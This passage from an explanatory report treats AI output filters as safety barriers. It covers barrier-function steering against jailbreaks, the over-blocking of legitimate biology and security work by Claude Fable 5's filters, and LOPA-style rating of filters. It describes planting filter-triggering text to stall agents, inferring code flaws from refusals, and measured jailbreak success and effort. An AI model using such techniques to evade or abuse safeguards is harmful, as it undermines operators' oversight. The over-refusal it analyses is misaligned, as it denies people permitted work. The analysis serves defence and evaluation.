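| Safe fallback | Stop | Level the wings and climb | Refuse, in most cases |

Text is in one respect easier to monitor than a truck, because software can read every token without sensor error. A chatbot that refuses to answer also usually does less harm than an aircraft that stops flying. The most serious problem is defining the unsafe region, and this problem already arises with robots.

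### A knife, a hot pan and a child

For robots controlled by foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, Kim and colleagues propose two separate checks. A decision gate checks the robot's plan before the robot acts, and an action gate adjusts the commands to its motors, for example with a control barrier function. The action gate can keep an arm from hitting a person, but it can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. It may also let the robot put a soft toy on a hot stove, since doing so need not cause a collision.

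Separate monitoring software can sometimes translate the meaning of a situation into a distance that the action gate can enforce. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan across a kitchen when a child walks towards its path. The monitoring software widens the robot's keep-out zone around the child from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, and the action gate then slows the robot and sends it round to a counter further away. If the decision gate had rejected the plan instead, the robot would have stopped with the hot pan still in its hand.

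The keep-out zone meets the engineers' requirements because the robot can measure a distance and calculate a path. But another part of the system first has to recognise that the pan is hot and that the person is a child. If that part misses the heat, the action gate will reliably enforce a distance of 0.3 metres, which is too short. The part that recognises hazards may itself be a foundation model, and may then miss the same things as the model that made the plan.

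### The case for treating a conversation as a machine in motion

Ramnauth and colleagues want to apply the same methods to conversation. They argue that most guardrails check one output at a time, whereas harm often builds up over many turns. Their example is a user who tells a mental-health chatbot that nobody would care if they disappeared. A reply suggesting some rest looks harmless by itself. But if such replies often lead to a point where the user has already decided to act, a system that predicts later turns should reject the reply and start a crisis procedure.

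They also distinguish detecting a violation from preventing one. A classifier's score is only a measurement until some rule restricts what the system may do next. They define the permitted actions in a state s as

A_safe(s) = {a : f(s, a, ξ) is in the safe set for every possible ξ}

where f gives the next state and ξ stands for everything the system can't control, including what the user does. This is the same idea as the shield that assumes the worst from its opponent, and it is a good description of what a real guarantee would require.

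A limit is much harder to calculate for a person than for a truck. Ramnauth and colleagues built a system that checks each reply before the user sees it, and they have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. In one illustration, the software scores the user's frustration at 0.82 and the empathy of a proposed reply at 0.21. The rule requires an empathy score of at least 0.50 when frustration is high, so the reply falls short by 0.29. If the operator allows a shortfall of 0.05, the software rejects this reply but would accept one that scored 0.47.

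The shortfall works like the truck's distance from the wall, except that no instrument can check the empathy score the way a tape measure can check the distance. Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives no absolute formal guarantee, because it has to estimate the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to quantify.

### Barriers inside the model

Other researchers apply barrier functions to the language model's internal calculations. Singh and colleagues treat the passage of a text through the model's layers as movement over time. They define

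h = γ − (toxicity score)

where a classifier calculates the score from the last token's activations and γ is the highest score they allow. Their safety layer makes small changes to the first token's activations so that h stays above a chosen margin. With γ = 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, for instance, the score may not exceed 0.4. They prove that the margin holds, under stated conditions, and illustrate it with simulations on a small model.

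The proof concerns an idealised model with continuous depth, and it leaves out the random choice of tokens. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this model and its score, not to the behaviour of a language model in use. Better mathematics might close that gap, but it wouldn't correct a wrong score. If a vicious insult gets a toxicity score of 0.2, h is 0.3 and the insult counts as safe under the theorem.

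In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier on four small open models. They trained a network to tell the activations of safe answers from those of unsafe ones and used its output as the barrier function. When the activations enter the region the network labels unsafe, a formula finds the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition. The correction takes about 2.4 milliseconds per token.

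The tests used nine kinds of known attack that also appeared in training, but with different harmful requests. A tenth attack, which adapts to the defence, was kept for the final test.

| Model | Known attacks, unprotected | Known attacks, with barrier | Adaptive attack, unprotected | Adaptive attack, with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
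| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The barrier stopped nearly all the known attacks. It helped a great deal against the adaptive attack on three models but much less on Gemma, where the results also varied widely across five training runs. Learned filters usually work better against known attacks than adaptive ones, and the use of control theory doesn't seem to have changed that here.

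Tran and colleagues can strengthen the correction by raising α, but this makes the model less useful. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%. But it also increased refusals of harmless test prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 55.7% to 37.8%. Even with α at 0.01, Qwen scored 13% on school mathematics problems, about half the unprotected model's score, although the other three models lost little or nothing.

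According to the theorem behind the method, the correction moves the activations towards the learned safe region or keeps them there, under assumptions about how they change from one token to the next. Tran and colleagues say this protects people only if the learned region matches what people mean by safe. An attacker therefore only has to find harmful text that the network classifies as safe.

### Defining failure by its consequences

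A more promising approach is to define the unsafe region by what happens in the world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that act as agents. It measures safety for a simulated car as the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent as the budget minus the total in the cart. Anyone can check these quantities without interpreting text.

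Their guardrail also looks ahead. It estimates the smallest margin that would ever occur if the agent did its best to stay safe from now on:

V = max over policies (min over time of the margin)

If V is negative, no policy can avoid failure. The researchers defined the unsafe region themselves, but they had to train a small language model to act as the monitor, by estimating V from text descriptions, and as the fallback, by choosing a recovery action.

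The training worked fairly well. When the fallback drove the simulated car by itself, it crashed or left the road in 18.8% of runs, compared with 13.2% for a version that received the true positions. However, the monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which the fallback failed to recover. In the shopping test, the guardrail kept the cart within a $50 budget in seven of eight cases. Ordinary code could enforce that budget in every case by refusing to pay more than $50, although it wouldn't choose which items to remove.

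Pandya and colleagues also show why refusal can be a poor fallback. They built a guardrail that stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger. It had the lowest failure rate, but it did not help more cars reach their goal, and a real car moving at speed can't be taken out of danger this way.

Their method needs a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful. Engineers can build one much more easily for cars and shopping carts than for the effects of a paragraph on its reader. Pandya and colleagues tried a modest version of the harder problem, in which the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. They supplied the correct manoeuvre, and the guardrail had to put it into words. This advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent enough, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%, because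 the car turned only if the driver followed the advice.

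## What harm do filters do to legitimate users?

A low factory rail built to stop trucks can also trip pedestrians, and a filter's false alarms similarly harm legitimate users. But the rail affects only people who walk past it, while a filter checks every user's requests. Because nearly all users mean no harm, even a small false-alarm rate affects many of them.

### The arithmetic of rare misuse

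Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service handles a million sessions, 100 of them malicious. A filter that blocks 99% of malicious sessions and 1% of legitimate ones would stop 99 of the 100, but it would also block about 10,000 legitimate sessions. Only about one in a hundred blocked sessions would be malicious, even though the filter classifies 99% of each group correctly.

In general, the share of blocks that stop a malicious session is

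πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of sessions that are malicious, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. When misuse is this rare, a lower f improves the result much more than a higher c. A perfect catch rate would stop only one more malicious session, but a tenfold cut in false alarms would spare about 9,000 legitimate ones:

| False-alarm rate | Malicious sessions stopped | Legitimate sessions blocked | Share of blocks that stop misuse |
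|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |

Whether 10,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed malicious session. In the first row, the filter blocks about 101 legitimate sessions for each malicious one it stops. If each false alarm wastes $5 of somebody's time, the filter prevents more harm than it causes when the average malicious session would have done more than about $500 of damage. A successful cyberattack can easily cost more than that, but many malicious sessions would fail even without the filter.

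An operator choosing a threshold also needs to know how many more legitimate sessions a stricter setting would block for each additional malicious session it stops. Suppose a milder setting would catch 95 of the 100 malicious sessions and wrongly flag 0.2% of the others. The stricter setting would then stop four more malicious sessions and block about 8,000 more legitimate ones. That is about 2,000 for each additional malicious session stopped, compared with the stricter setting's overall average of 101.

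### Claude Fable 5's wide margin

Anthropic knew that its filters for Claude Fable 5 would block many harmless requests. It uses what it calls a safety margin, which means a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, Anthropic says it intentionally blocked almost all queries at launch.

The company's launch figure, that over 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, leaves room for up to 50,000 affected sessions in every million. Not all of these were mistakes. Anthropic's published list for cybersecurity distinguishes four kinds of request:

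| Category | Example | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its own systems | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
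| Benign use | Debugging; studying how existing malware works | Allow |

When the filter blocks a penetration tester, it does what Anthropic set it to do, so the block isn't strictly a false alarm. But the tester still can't use the model for the job, and published false-alarm rates can leave out this harm.

Security researchers have complained that filters block their legitimate work. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* that ChatGPT and Claude may refuse to analyse how someone could exploit a flaw even when the product's owner has authorised the research. Better training would not fully solve this because, as Anthropic acknowledges, legitimate and harmful security work differ in who is doing it and with what authorisation, and the text of a request can't prove either.

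Legitimate biology research can also resemble dangerous work. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. At launch, the filter was not designed to distinguish such research from dangerous work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered a switch "sometimes comically" broad.

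AI developers objected to separate limits on their own field. Fortune (2026) quoted one critic who thought that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. It also quoted Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found the model considerably better than nearly every other public model he had used. Both reactions are reasonable, since the filters mainly hindered work in a few fields and left most other users with a stronger model.

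### What changed after the launch

The classifier that Anthropic added before the model's return in July made false alarms more common in routine programming. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the filter. In its tests, this cut biology-related switches to another model by about 85%. Users should now see far fewer switches when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

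Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber filters. Part of that reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

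The Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at cyber tasks, and that the filters will still block some benign requests. The filters can still intervene less often than before, because Anthropic removed a common activity from the blocked list while staying cautious about the rest.

Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong filters in both fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 through programmes the company recently expanded.

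### Comparing refusal rates

These figures are hard to compare with refusal rates for other models, or even with Anthropic's earlier ones, because the units differ. The best filter in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison refused 0.05% of requests, whereas the launch figure for Fable 5 counts sessions. If flags are independent, a filter that refuses 0.05% of requests would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 100 requests each. A company that reports refusals per request can therefore look about a hundred times more lenient than one that reports them per session, even if their filters are identical.

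A published rate may also cover the model alone rather than the model with its filters. The Anthropic system card for Fable 5 reports that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing or bias. A biologist who ran into the filters at launch would have found harmless requests blocked much more often than that. A fair comparison between companies would require sending the same prompts to the complete products that customers use.

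Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance, because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents program, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. If the safeguards explain the whole gap, they make the public version fail about one in twelve of the tasks the model can otherwise do. The effect on ordinary programmers may well be smaller, since a benchmark can contain a larger share of security-related tasks than their work does.

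### Warnings and remedies withheld

Amer and colleagues argue that a filter may withhold permitted information that people need to recognise a danger, find a remedy or see that the policy itself is defective. Even a filter that stopped every unsafe output could create risk this way. They ask anyone who proposes a restriction to assess the harm from what it blocks as well as from what it allows.

Drug research shows how large this harm might be. Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many medicines. Anthropic reports that nearly half of its designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Fable 5.1 sends this kind of request to an Opus model, so researchers outside the access programme can't use the stronger model for it. The comparison doesn't include the Opus models, so how much these researchers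 lose is uncertain.

For an everyday medical question, the loss was probably smaller. A patient who asked Fable 5 about a blood test in June might have received a weaker model's answer, but would still have received one. A complete refusal could do more harm, for example if it kept someone from learning that two household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

Filters can also make it harder for outsiders to measure what a model can do. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests that triggered its safeguards. A weaker Claude model would probably have answered many of the blocked questions correctly, so a drop this large suggests that the testers received no answers to those questions or counted them as wrong. Removing the filters would not fully solve the problem, since the score would then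 describe a product that the public can't use. Companies can reduce the problem by publishing scores with and without filters, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench.

### False alarms set off on purpose

A light curtain stops its machine whenever something breaks the beam, so anyone can halt production by waving a rag through it, which isn't possible with a steel rail. A learned filter is more like the curtain. If it scores a whole conversation, text from a stranger counts towards the score and could help get a legitimate user blocked.

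Someone could therefore plant a passage that resembles a forbidden request in a web page or a shared document. An agent that read it might lose access to its strongest model or stop. This may be easier than an ordinary prompt injection, because the passage would only have to trigger the filter, not get the model to follow instructions. In a job where many agents wait for one another's results, one blocked agent could hold up all of them.

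This risk follows from how such filters work, but it is unclear how often anyone has tried to exploit it. An operator could score outside documents separately and discard a suspicious one while the rest of the job continues. But a malicious user might then put a forbidden request in a document, where the filter is more lenient.

### What a refusal gives away

Users can also learn something from a block. In *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (October 2026), the security company CrowdStrike describes what it calls guardrail-based vulnerability discovery. The idea is that guardrails meant to keep AI models from helping attackers can point to problems that defenders can interpret and act on. If a filter tends to block questions about code with serious flaws, for instance, a block is a reason to examine that code.

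A filter with fewer false alarms annoys fewer people, but each refusal reveals more about whether the code has a serious flaw. Suppose 10 of 1,000 pieces of code have such a flaw, and the filter blocks questions about nine of them. If it also blocks questions about 1% of the sound pieces, or about ten, nearly half of the blocked pieces are flawed. If it blocks questions about 10% of the sound pieces, or 99, only one blocked piece in twelve is flawed.

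Attackers could presumably draw the same conclusions as defenders, but the filter still withholds the exploit, so they would have to do the remaining work themselves or with another model. Operators can limit the leak by watching for accounts that collect many refusals, although legitimate security researchers will also collect many.

### Whether people take less care

A guardrail may also make people less careful about the risks it protects them from. Amer and colleagues warn that neither a guardrail nor a person who merely approves its decisions can replace judgement. Their argument is ethical, and they did not measure people's behaviour.

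The incidents in Anthropic's cyber tests suggest that people may be less careful when they expect a barrier. Testers told Claude that it had no internet access when a configuration error had left it connected, so at least some people relied on a barrier that wasn't there. But they might not have been more careful if they had never expected one. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar teams working with and without a filter, and watch how thoroughly each checks its work.

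There is clearer evidence that companies take on more risk because they have filters. Anthropic says its broad biology filter enabled it to make Fable 5 available to users in other fields. This decision was deliberate and may well have been a good one. But without the filter, Anthropic would have released the model later, so the filter benefits the public less than a comparison of the model with and without it would suggest.

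### Visible and silent blocks

How much harm a block does depends on what happens to the blocked request. When Fable 5's filter sends a request to a weaker model, the user gets a notice and usually an answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Claude Code completed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching exactly, but the diverted requests clearly still produced some useful work. On another benchmark, OSWorld 2.0, Anthropic scored every task in which the safeguards intervened as zero.

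A silent limit can do more damage than a visible one because the user has no reason to distrust the result. Anthropic planned a silent limit for people who use Claude to develop competing models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the plan, under which the software would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal calculations. It would not switch models or tell the user. The article expresses concern about the small number of people who study AI and spread understanding of it outside the leading companies. Such a researcher might publish a wrong result without knowing the software had weakened the model.

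Most users benefit more from being told about a block than from the protection silent blocking offers. Someone who knows about a block can rephrase the request, use another model or complain, and outsiders can count the false alarms. Silent blocking does give attackers less information, since a visible block helps them refine their prompts and may reveal which code has flaws.

A way to appeal also helps with cases that can't be settled from the text alone. A penetration tester can prove to a verification programme who they are and whom they work for, which they can't do in a prompt. But the programmes have gaps. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, so an equally qualified researcher abroad had to keep using the filtered version.

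### The space behind the barrier

Installers leave clear floor behind a steel rail so that it can bend without hitting anyone. A filter's safety margin does a similar job. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and if the margin is wide, that behaviour is likely to be one Anthropic considered probably harmless. Anthropic put the Amazon researchers' result in this group. A narrower margin would have blocked fewer programmers, but similar small failures would more often have exposed something dangerous. A universal jailbreak would get past both the margin and the core protections.

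The margin also let Anthropic release Fable 5 before it had more precise biology filters. Anthropic estimates that waiting for them would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Users in other fields got the model sooner, but many people with ordinary health questions had to wait until August for its answers. The first professional biologists gained access to Mythos 5.1's biology abilities only in September.

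## How could a filter be tested and rated as a barrier is?

Crash tests provide ratings for steel barriers, but there is no agreed test that would give a learned filter a comparable rating. Chemical engineers have a method for rating safeguards numerically, even ones as different as relief valves and trained operators, and much of that method also applies to filters.

### Failure on demand

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will happen despite the safeguards. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, it uses deliberately cautious rules to combine the frequency of the cause, the probability that each protective layer fails and the severity of the consequence.

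The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. The risk reduction factor is 1/PFD. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck runs out of control towards a walkway once every two years, and that the rail fails to stop one such truck in 100. The rail has a PFD of 0.01 and a risk reduction factor of 100. A truck reaches the walkway 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 times a year, or once in 200 years on average.

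For a learned filter, a demand is a forbidden output that the model has produced, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the filter's miss rate on such outputs. A filter that misses 5% has a risk reduction factor of 20. A rail may go years without a demand, but the filter on a popular service could face hundreds a day. At 200 demands a day, this filter would let through ten forbidden outputs.

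### Seven criteria for credit

LOPA gives a safeguard credit for reducing risk only if it qualifies as an independent protection layer. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, lists seven attributes that CCPS has proposed for such layers. A learned filter meets some of them much better than others:

| Criterion | What it requires | How far a learned filter meets it |
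|---|---|---|
| Independence | Neither the cause of the accident nor the failure of another layer disables this one | Partly: the filter runs separately, but one disguised prompt can defeat both model and filter |
| Functionality | It works in all real operating conditions, and fast enough | Only in conditions like those tested; many open filters miss far more in long texts |
| Integrity | It reduces risk by the claimed amount | Tests can show this for a fixed mix of demands, but not for adaptive attackers |
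| Reliability | It keeps working to specification for a stated period | Partly: the weights don't wear out, but attackers learn |
| Auditability | People can check regularly that it still works | Mostly: operators can log every verdict and repeat any test |
| Access security | Controls make unauthorised changes unlikely | Yes against users, if the operator protects the weights and threshold; not against the operator |
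| Management of change | Someone reviews and approves each change beforehand | Yes, if the operator controls every version |

In Primatech's example, an operator's error starts an accident, so engineers can't credit a safeguard as independent if it needs the same operator to respond. A jailbreak is similar, because the attacker's prompt both gets the model to answer and shapes the output that the filter has to check.

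When two safeguards depend on each other, LOPA credits only one, and the cautious choice is to credit the one more likely to fail. This ignores some of the protection. Two partly correlated layers that each miss 10% might together miss only 5.5%, but LOPA would count 10%. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, say that engineers have to use a fuller method, such as fault tree analysis, when layers aren't independent. For filters, Yang recommends choosing layers that work in different ways and then measuring how they perform together.

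Bridges and Dowell, two of the originators of LOPA, have seen some companies misuse it by counting one safety system as two independent ones. The system has two sensors and two valves, but both halves share the same control logic, so the calculated failure probability comes out too low. An operator who counts two classifiers trained on the same examples as two full layers makes much the same mistake.

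### Everything that can disable the safeguard

A PFD also has to cover everything that could stop the safeguard from working. A relief valve protects a vessel only if the pipe to it is open, but maintenance staff sometimes close another valve in that pipe and forget to reopen it. In several company studies that Bridges and colleagues describe, the relief valve itself had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. The probability that somebody had left the other valve closed was higher, between 0.01 and 0.04, even though it was tagged as sealed open. Industry guidance therefore sets the PFD of this arrangement at 0.1 until the site proves that it makes this error less often or installs something that prevents it.

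For a filter, the equivalent of the pipe is all the software around the classifier, which has to send every output to the classifier, apply the right threshold and stop the text in time. The programming error that let 128 tokens past Anthropic's prototype was a failure in this software, and a test of the classifier alone would not have found it. The filter's PFD therefore has to be measured on the complete product.

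Many companies take their PFDs from handbooks without checking that their own equipment performs as well. Bridges and colleagues point out that a relief valve in clean gas has a very different reliability from one in acid. A filter tested on chatbot conversations may likewise do much worse on an agent's computer commands.

They also want companies to record near misses, including each time someone finds that a protective layer has failed. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for each actual loss, but estimate that companies now report about two. Filter operators could do this fairly easily by recording each forbidden output that one layer missed and a later one caught. But a forbidden output that every layer missed leaves no alert in the logs, so someone also has to review samples of the traffic that passed.

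### What 3,000 trials without a miss show

If a filter's true miss rate is p, the probability that it catches everything in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a filter misses nothing in 3,000 trials, the result supports a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.001, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence, because a filter with a higher miss rate would miss at least once in more than 95% of such tests. If the filter misses once, the tester would need about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim.

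The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are really 30 requests, each worded in 100 ways, and the filter either catches every wording of a request or misses them all. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and a perfect result supports only a miss rate below about 9.5%. Testers can also overcount trials if they send forbidden requests to the complete product. If the model itself refuses 90% of 3,000 requests, only 300 test the filter, and a perfect result supports a miss rate below about 1%.

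Someone also has to decide which outputs are forbidden. For one of Yang's collections, an independent person relabelled all 224 candidate examples without seeing the original labels, and disagreed with 31 of those labels. Yang sensibly tested only on examples where both labels agreed, but this removes borderline cases, which real traffic contains and which are probably harder for a filter. A claimed miss rate of 0.1% also means little if people disagree about whether 14% of the cases are forbidden.

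The definition of a miss can matter even more. One of Yang's judges, recorded as GPT-5.5, missed 1.4% of dangerous actions when referrals to a human counted as catches, and 9.8% when they counted as misses.

Even a well-designed test covers only demands like those in it. Yang's rule filter, for instance, did far worse on the unfamiliar collection than on the other two. An adaptive attacker looks for the kinds of output the test left out, so more trials from a fixed list can't put an upper limit on that attacker's chance of success.

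For skilled attackers, a rating could instead measure effort, just as safe makers rate safes by how long they resist a burglar with tools. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours of attacking the strongest filter that Cunningham and colleagues tested. If testers find vulnerabilities at a constant average rate, we can be 95% confident that each takes at least 370 hours to find on average. At $100 an hour, a similar attacker would expect to spend $37,000 or more to find one. But better tools could make the search faster and cheaper.

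### A judge that changed without notice

Software can change without anyone who relies on it noticing, whereas people can see when a factory has replaced a rail. For example, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as the judge of a set of test actions, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave the verdicts in 50 of the 112 batches.

In 12 of those batches, the switch followed a refusal. In 36, the only trace was a field in each reply's record that named the model, and anyone who didn't save that field would have attributed the results to Opus 5. Yang doesn't explain why the switches happened. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the collection that was hardest for the rule filter, but only 32% of those in the collection used to tune the filter, so comparing the two collections would partly have meant comparing two models.

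A change of version can move a filter's error rates a long way, as two versions of another judge, Claude Sonnet, show:

| Version | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21 of 560 (4%) | 76 of 379 (20%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 95 of 560 (17%) | 4 of 379 (1%) |

An operator who upgraded automatically would get far fewer false alarms but more than four times as many misses. Part of this difference comes from Yang presenting the tasks somewhat differently in the two runs. In an earlier run, a judge recorded as the same Sonnet 4.6 missed 38 dangerous actions and blocked only 6 harmless ones. Test conditions therefore have to stay fixed along with the version. The overlap between judges' misses changed much less than their individual miss rates, so some findings about a stack may still hold after an upgrade.

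The management-of-change criterion requires someone to approve a change before it happens. An operator who rents a judge model from another company can come close to meeting it by requesting an exact version, recording which model produced each verdict, and rejecting verdicts from any other model.

### What a rating would have to state

In the American standard for factory rails, a code such as I9-5 can be short because the test method fixes nearly everything else. A filter's rating would have to include much more. An invented example might look like this:

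| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Policy | Working exploit code, as defined in a published list |
| Languages | English, Spanish and Mandarin |
| Input length | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Versions | Filter 2.4 on model 5.2, with a threshold of 0.6 |
| Miss rate on fixed tests | Below 0.1% in each language, at 95% confidence |
| Attacker effort | 1,000 hours by 20 experts with automated tools; one narrow jailbreak |
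| False alarms | 0.05% of requests; 2% of sessions |
| Expiry | After six months, or when any listed version or setting changes |

A filter's rating needs to include the threshold and the false-alarm rate, because an operator can always reduce misses by blocking more. It also needs an expiry date, because attackers may find new techniques even if the filter and the model stay the same.

Each added condition makes the test larger. Supporting a claim that the miss rate is below 0.1% in each of three languages takes 9,000 trials without a miss, and supporting it separately for short, medium and long texts in each language takes 27,000. Software can run that many trials, but people have to check at least some of the labels, and experts would still need to spend hours attacking the filter.

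Amer and colleagues similarly recommend writing a policy that no filter can enforce exactly as a tolerated error rate under a stated pattern of use and adversary, and naming who reviews the errors. They also ask people who make safety claims to distinguish what they have proved, what they have measured and what they expect. In the example above, the miss rate is a measurement, and the idea that it will hold for six months is an expectation.

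### Grading the jailbreak

Anthropic has proposed a scale for a narrower purpose, which is to describe how serious a jailbreak is once somebody has found it. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four measures:

| Measure | What raises the score |
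|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain the technique more easily |

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Assessors may raise it, for instance if there is no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be.

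Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw. Discoverability can instead raise the score. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept secret, scores zero for discoverability but would get the full score if it became public.

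The scale could have helped in the dispute over the Amazon researchers' result. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could do the same things, so the capability gain would presumably have been very low. But the score depends on judgement, and a company that grades jailbreaks of its own filter has an interest in giving low scores. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for outside criticism.

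A severity level rates one hole in a filter, not the whole filter. But a filter's rating could include the highest severity level found and the effort testers put in, for example "1,000 hours of expert attack, nothing above CJS-2".

### Government guidance and technical standards

The British government's institute published guidance on testing safeguards before it changed its name in February 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to do five things:

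1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including who the attackers are.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence from expert attacks, fixed tests and automated tests, and have outsiders collect or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and justify that decision.

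These steps cover much of what a rating needs, but they include no common pass mark, so two developers could both follow them and end up with filters of very different strength. The AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has used public contests, which its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes as a unique way to assess security under adversarial pressure.

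International standards bodies have treated AI in machines and industrial plants as a matter of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) distinguishes AI inside a safety function from an ordinary safety function around a machine that AI controls. A learned filter is AI inside a safety function. The collision-avoidance layer on an F-16 would be an ordinary safety function if a learned program flew the aircraft.

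According to the report, mature functional safety standards don't cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it. Developers of ordinary safety software start from a specification and test against it, whereas a learned component gets its behaviour mostly from data. If it keeps learning in use, its behaviour drifts from what the engineers tested. A filter with frozen weights doesn't drift, but it still lacks a complete specification.

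The 2024 document offers information and possible methods, and its successor is meant to add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body, describes the successor's first part as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI adds that the text will consider how security threats can affect safety, which is relevant to jailbreaks. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

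### European law on learned safety components

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. It requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. One category is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to a European Parliament summary. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) notes that people who modify machinery will also have to assess the risks, which is a legal form of change control.

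Intertek (2025), a testing company, thinks a frozen model counts as "self-evolving" because a trained model is unpredictable in the same way whether or not it keeps learning. On this reading, most learned safety components would need an outside assessment. But Intertek sells such assessments, and the wording could also mean only systems that change during use.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added further duties for learned safety components in machinery, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment resolved the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation by moving machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German workplace safety and standards body KAN, reports that the law was published on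 24 July. The European Commission now has to write the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation.

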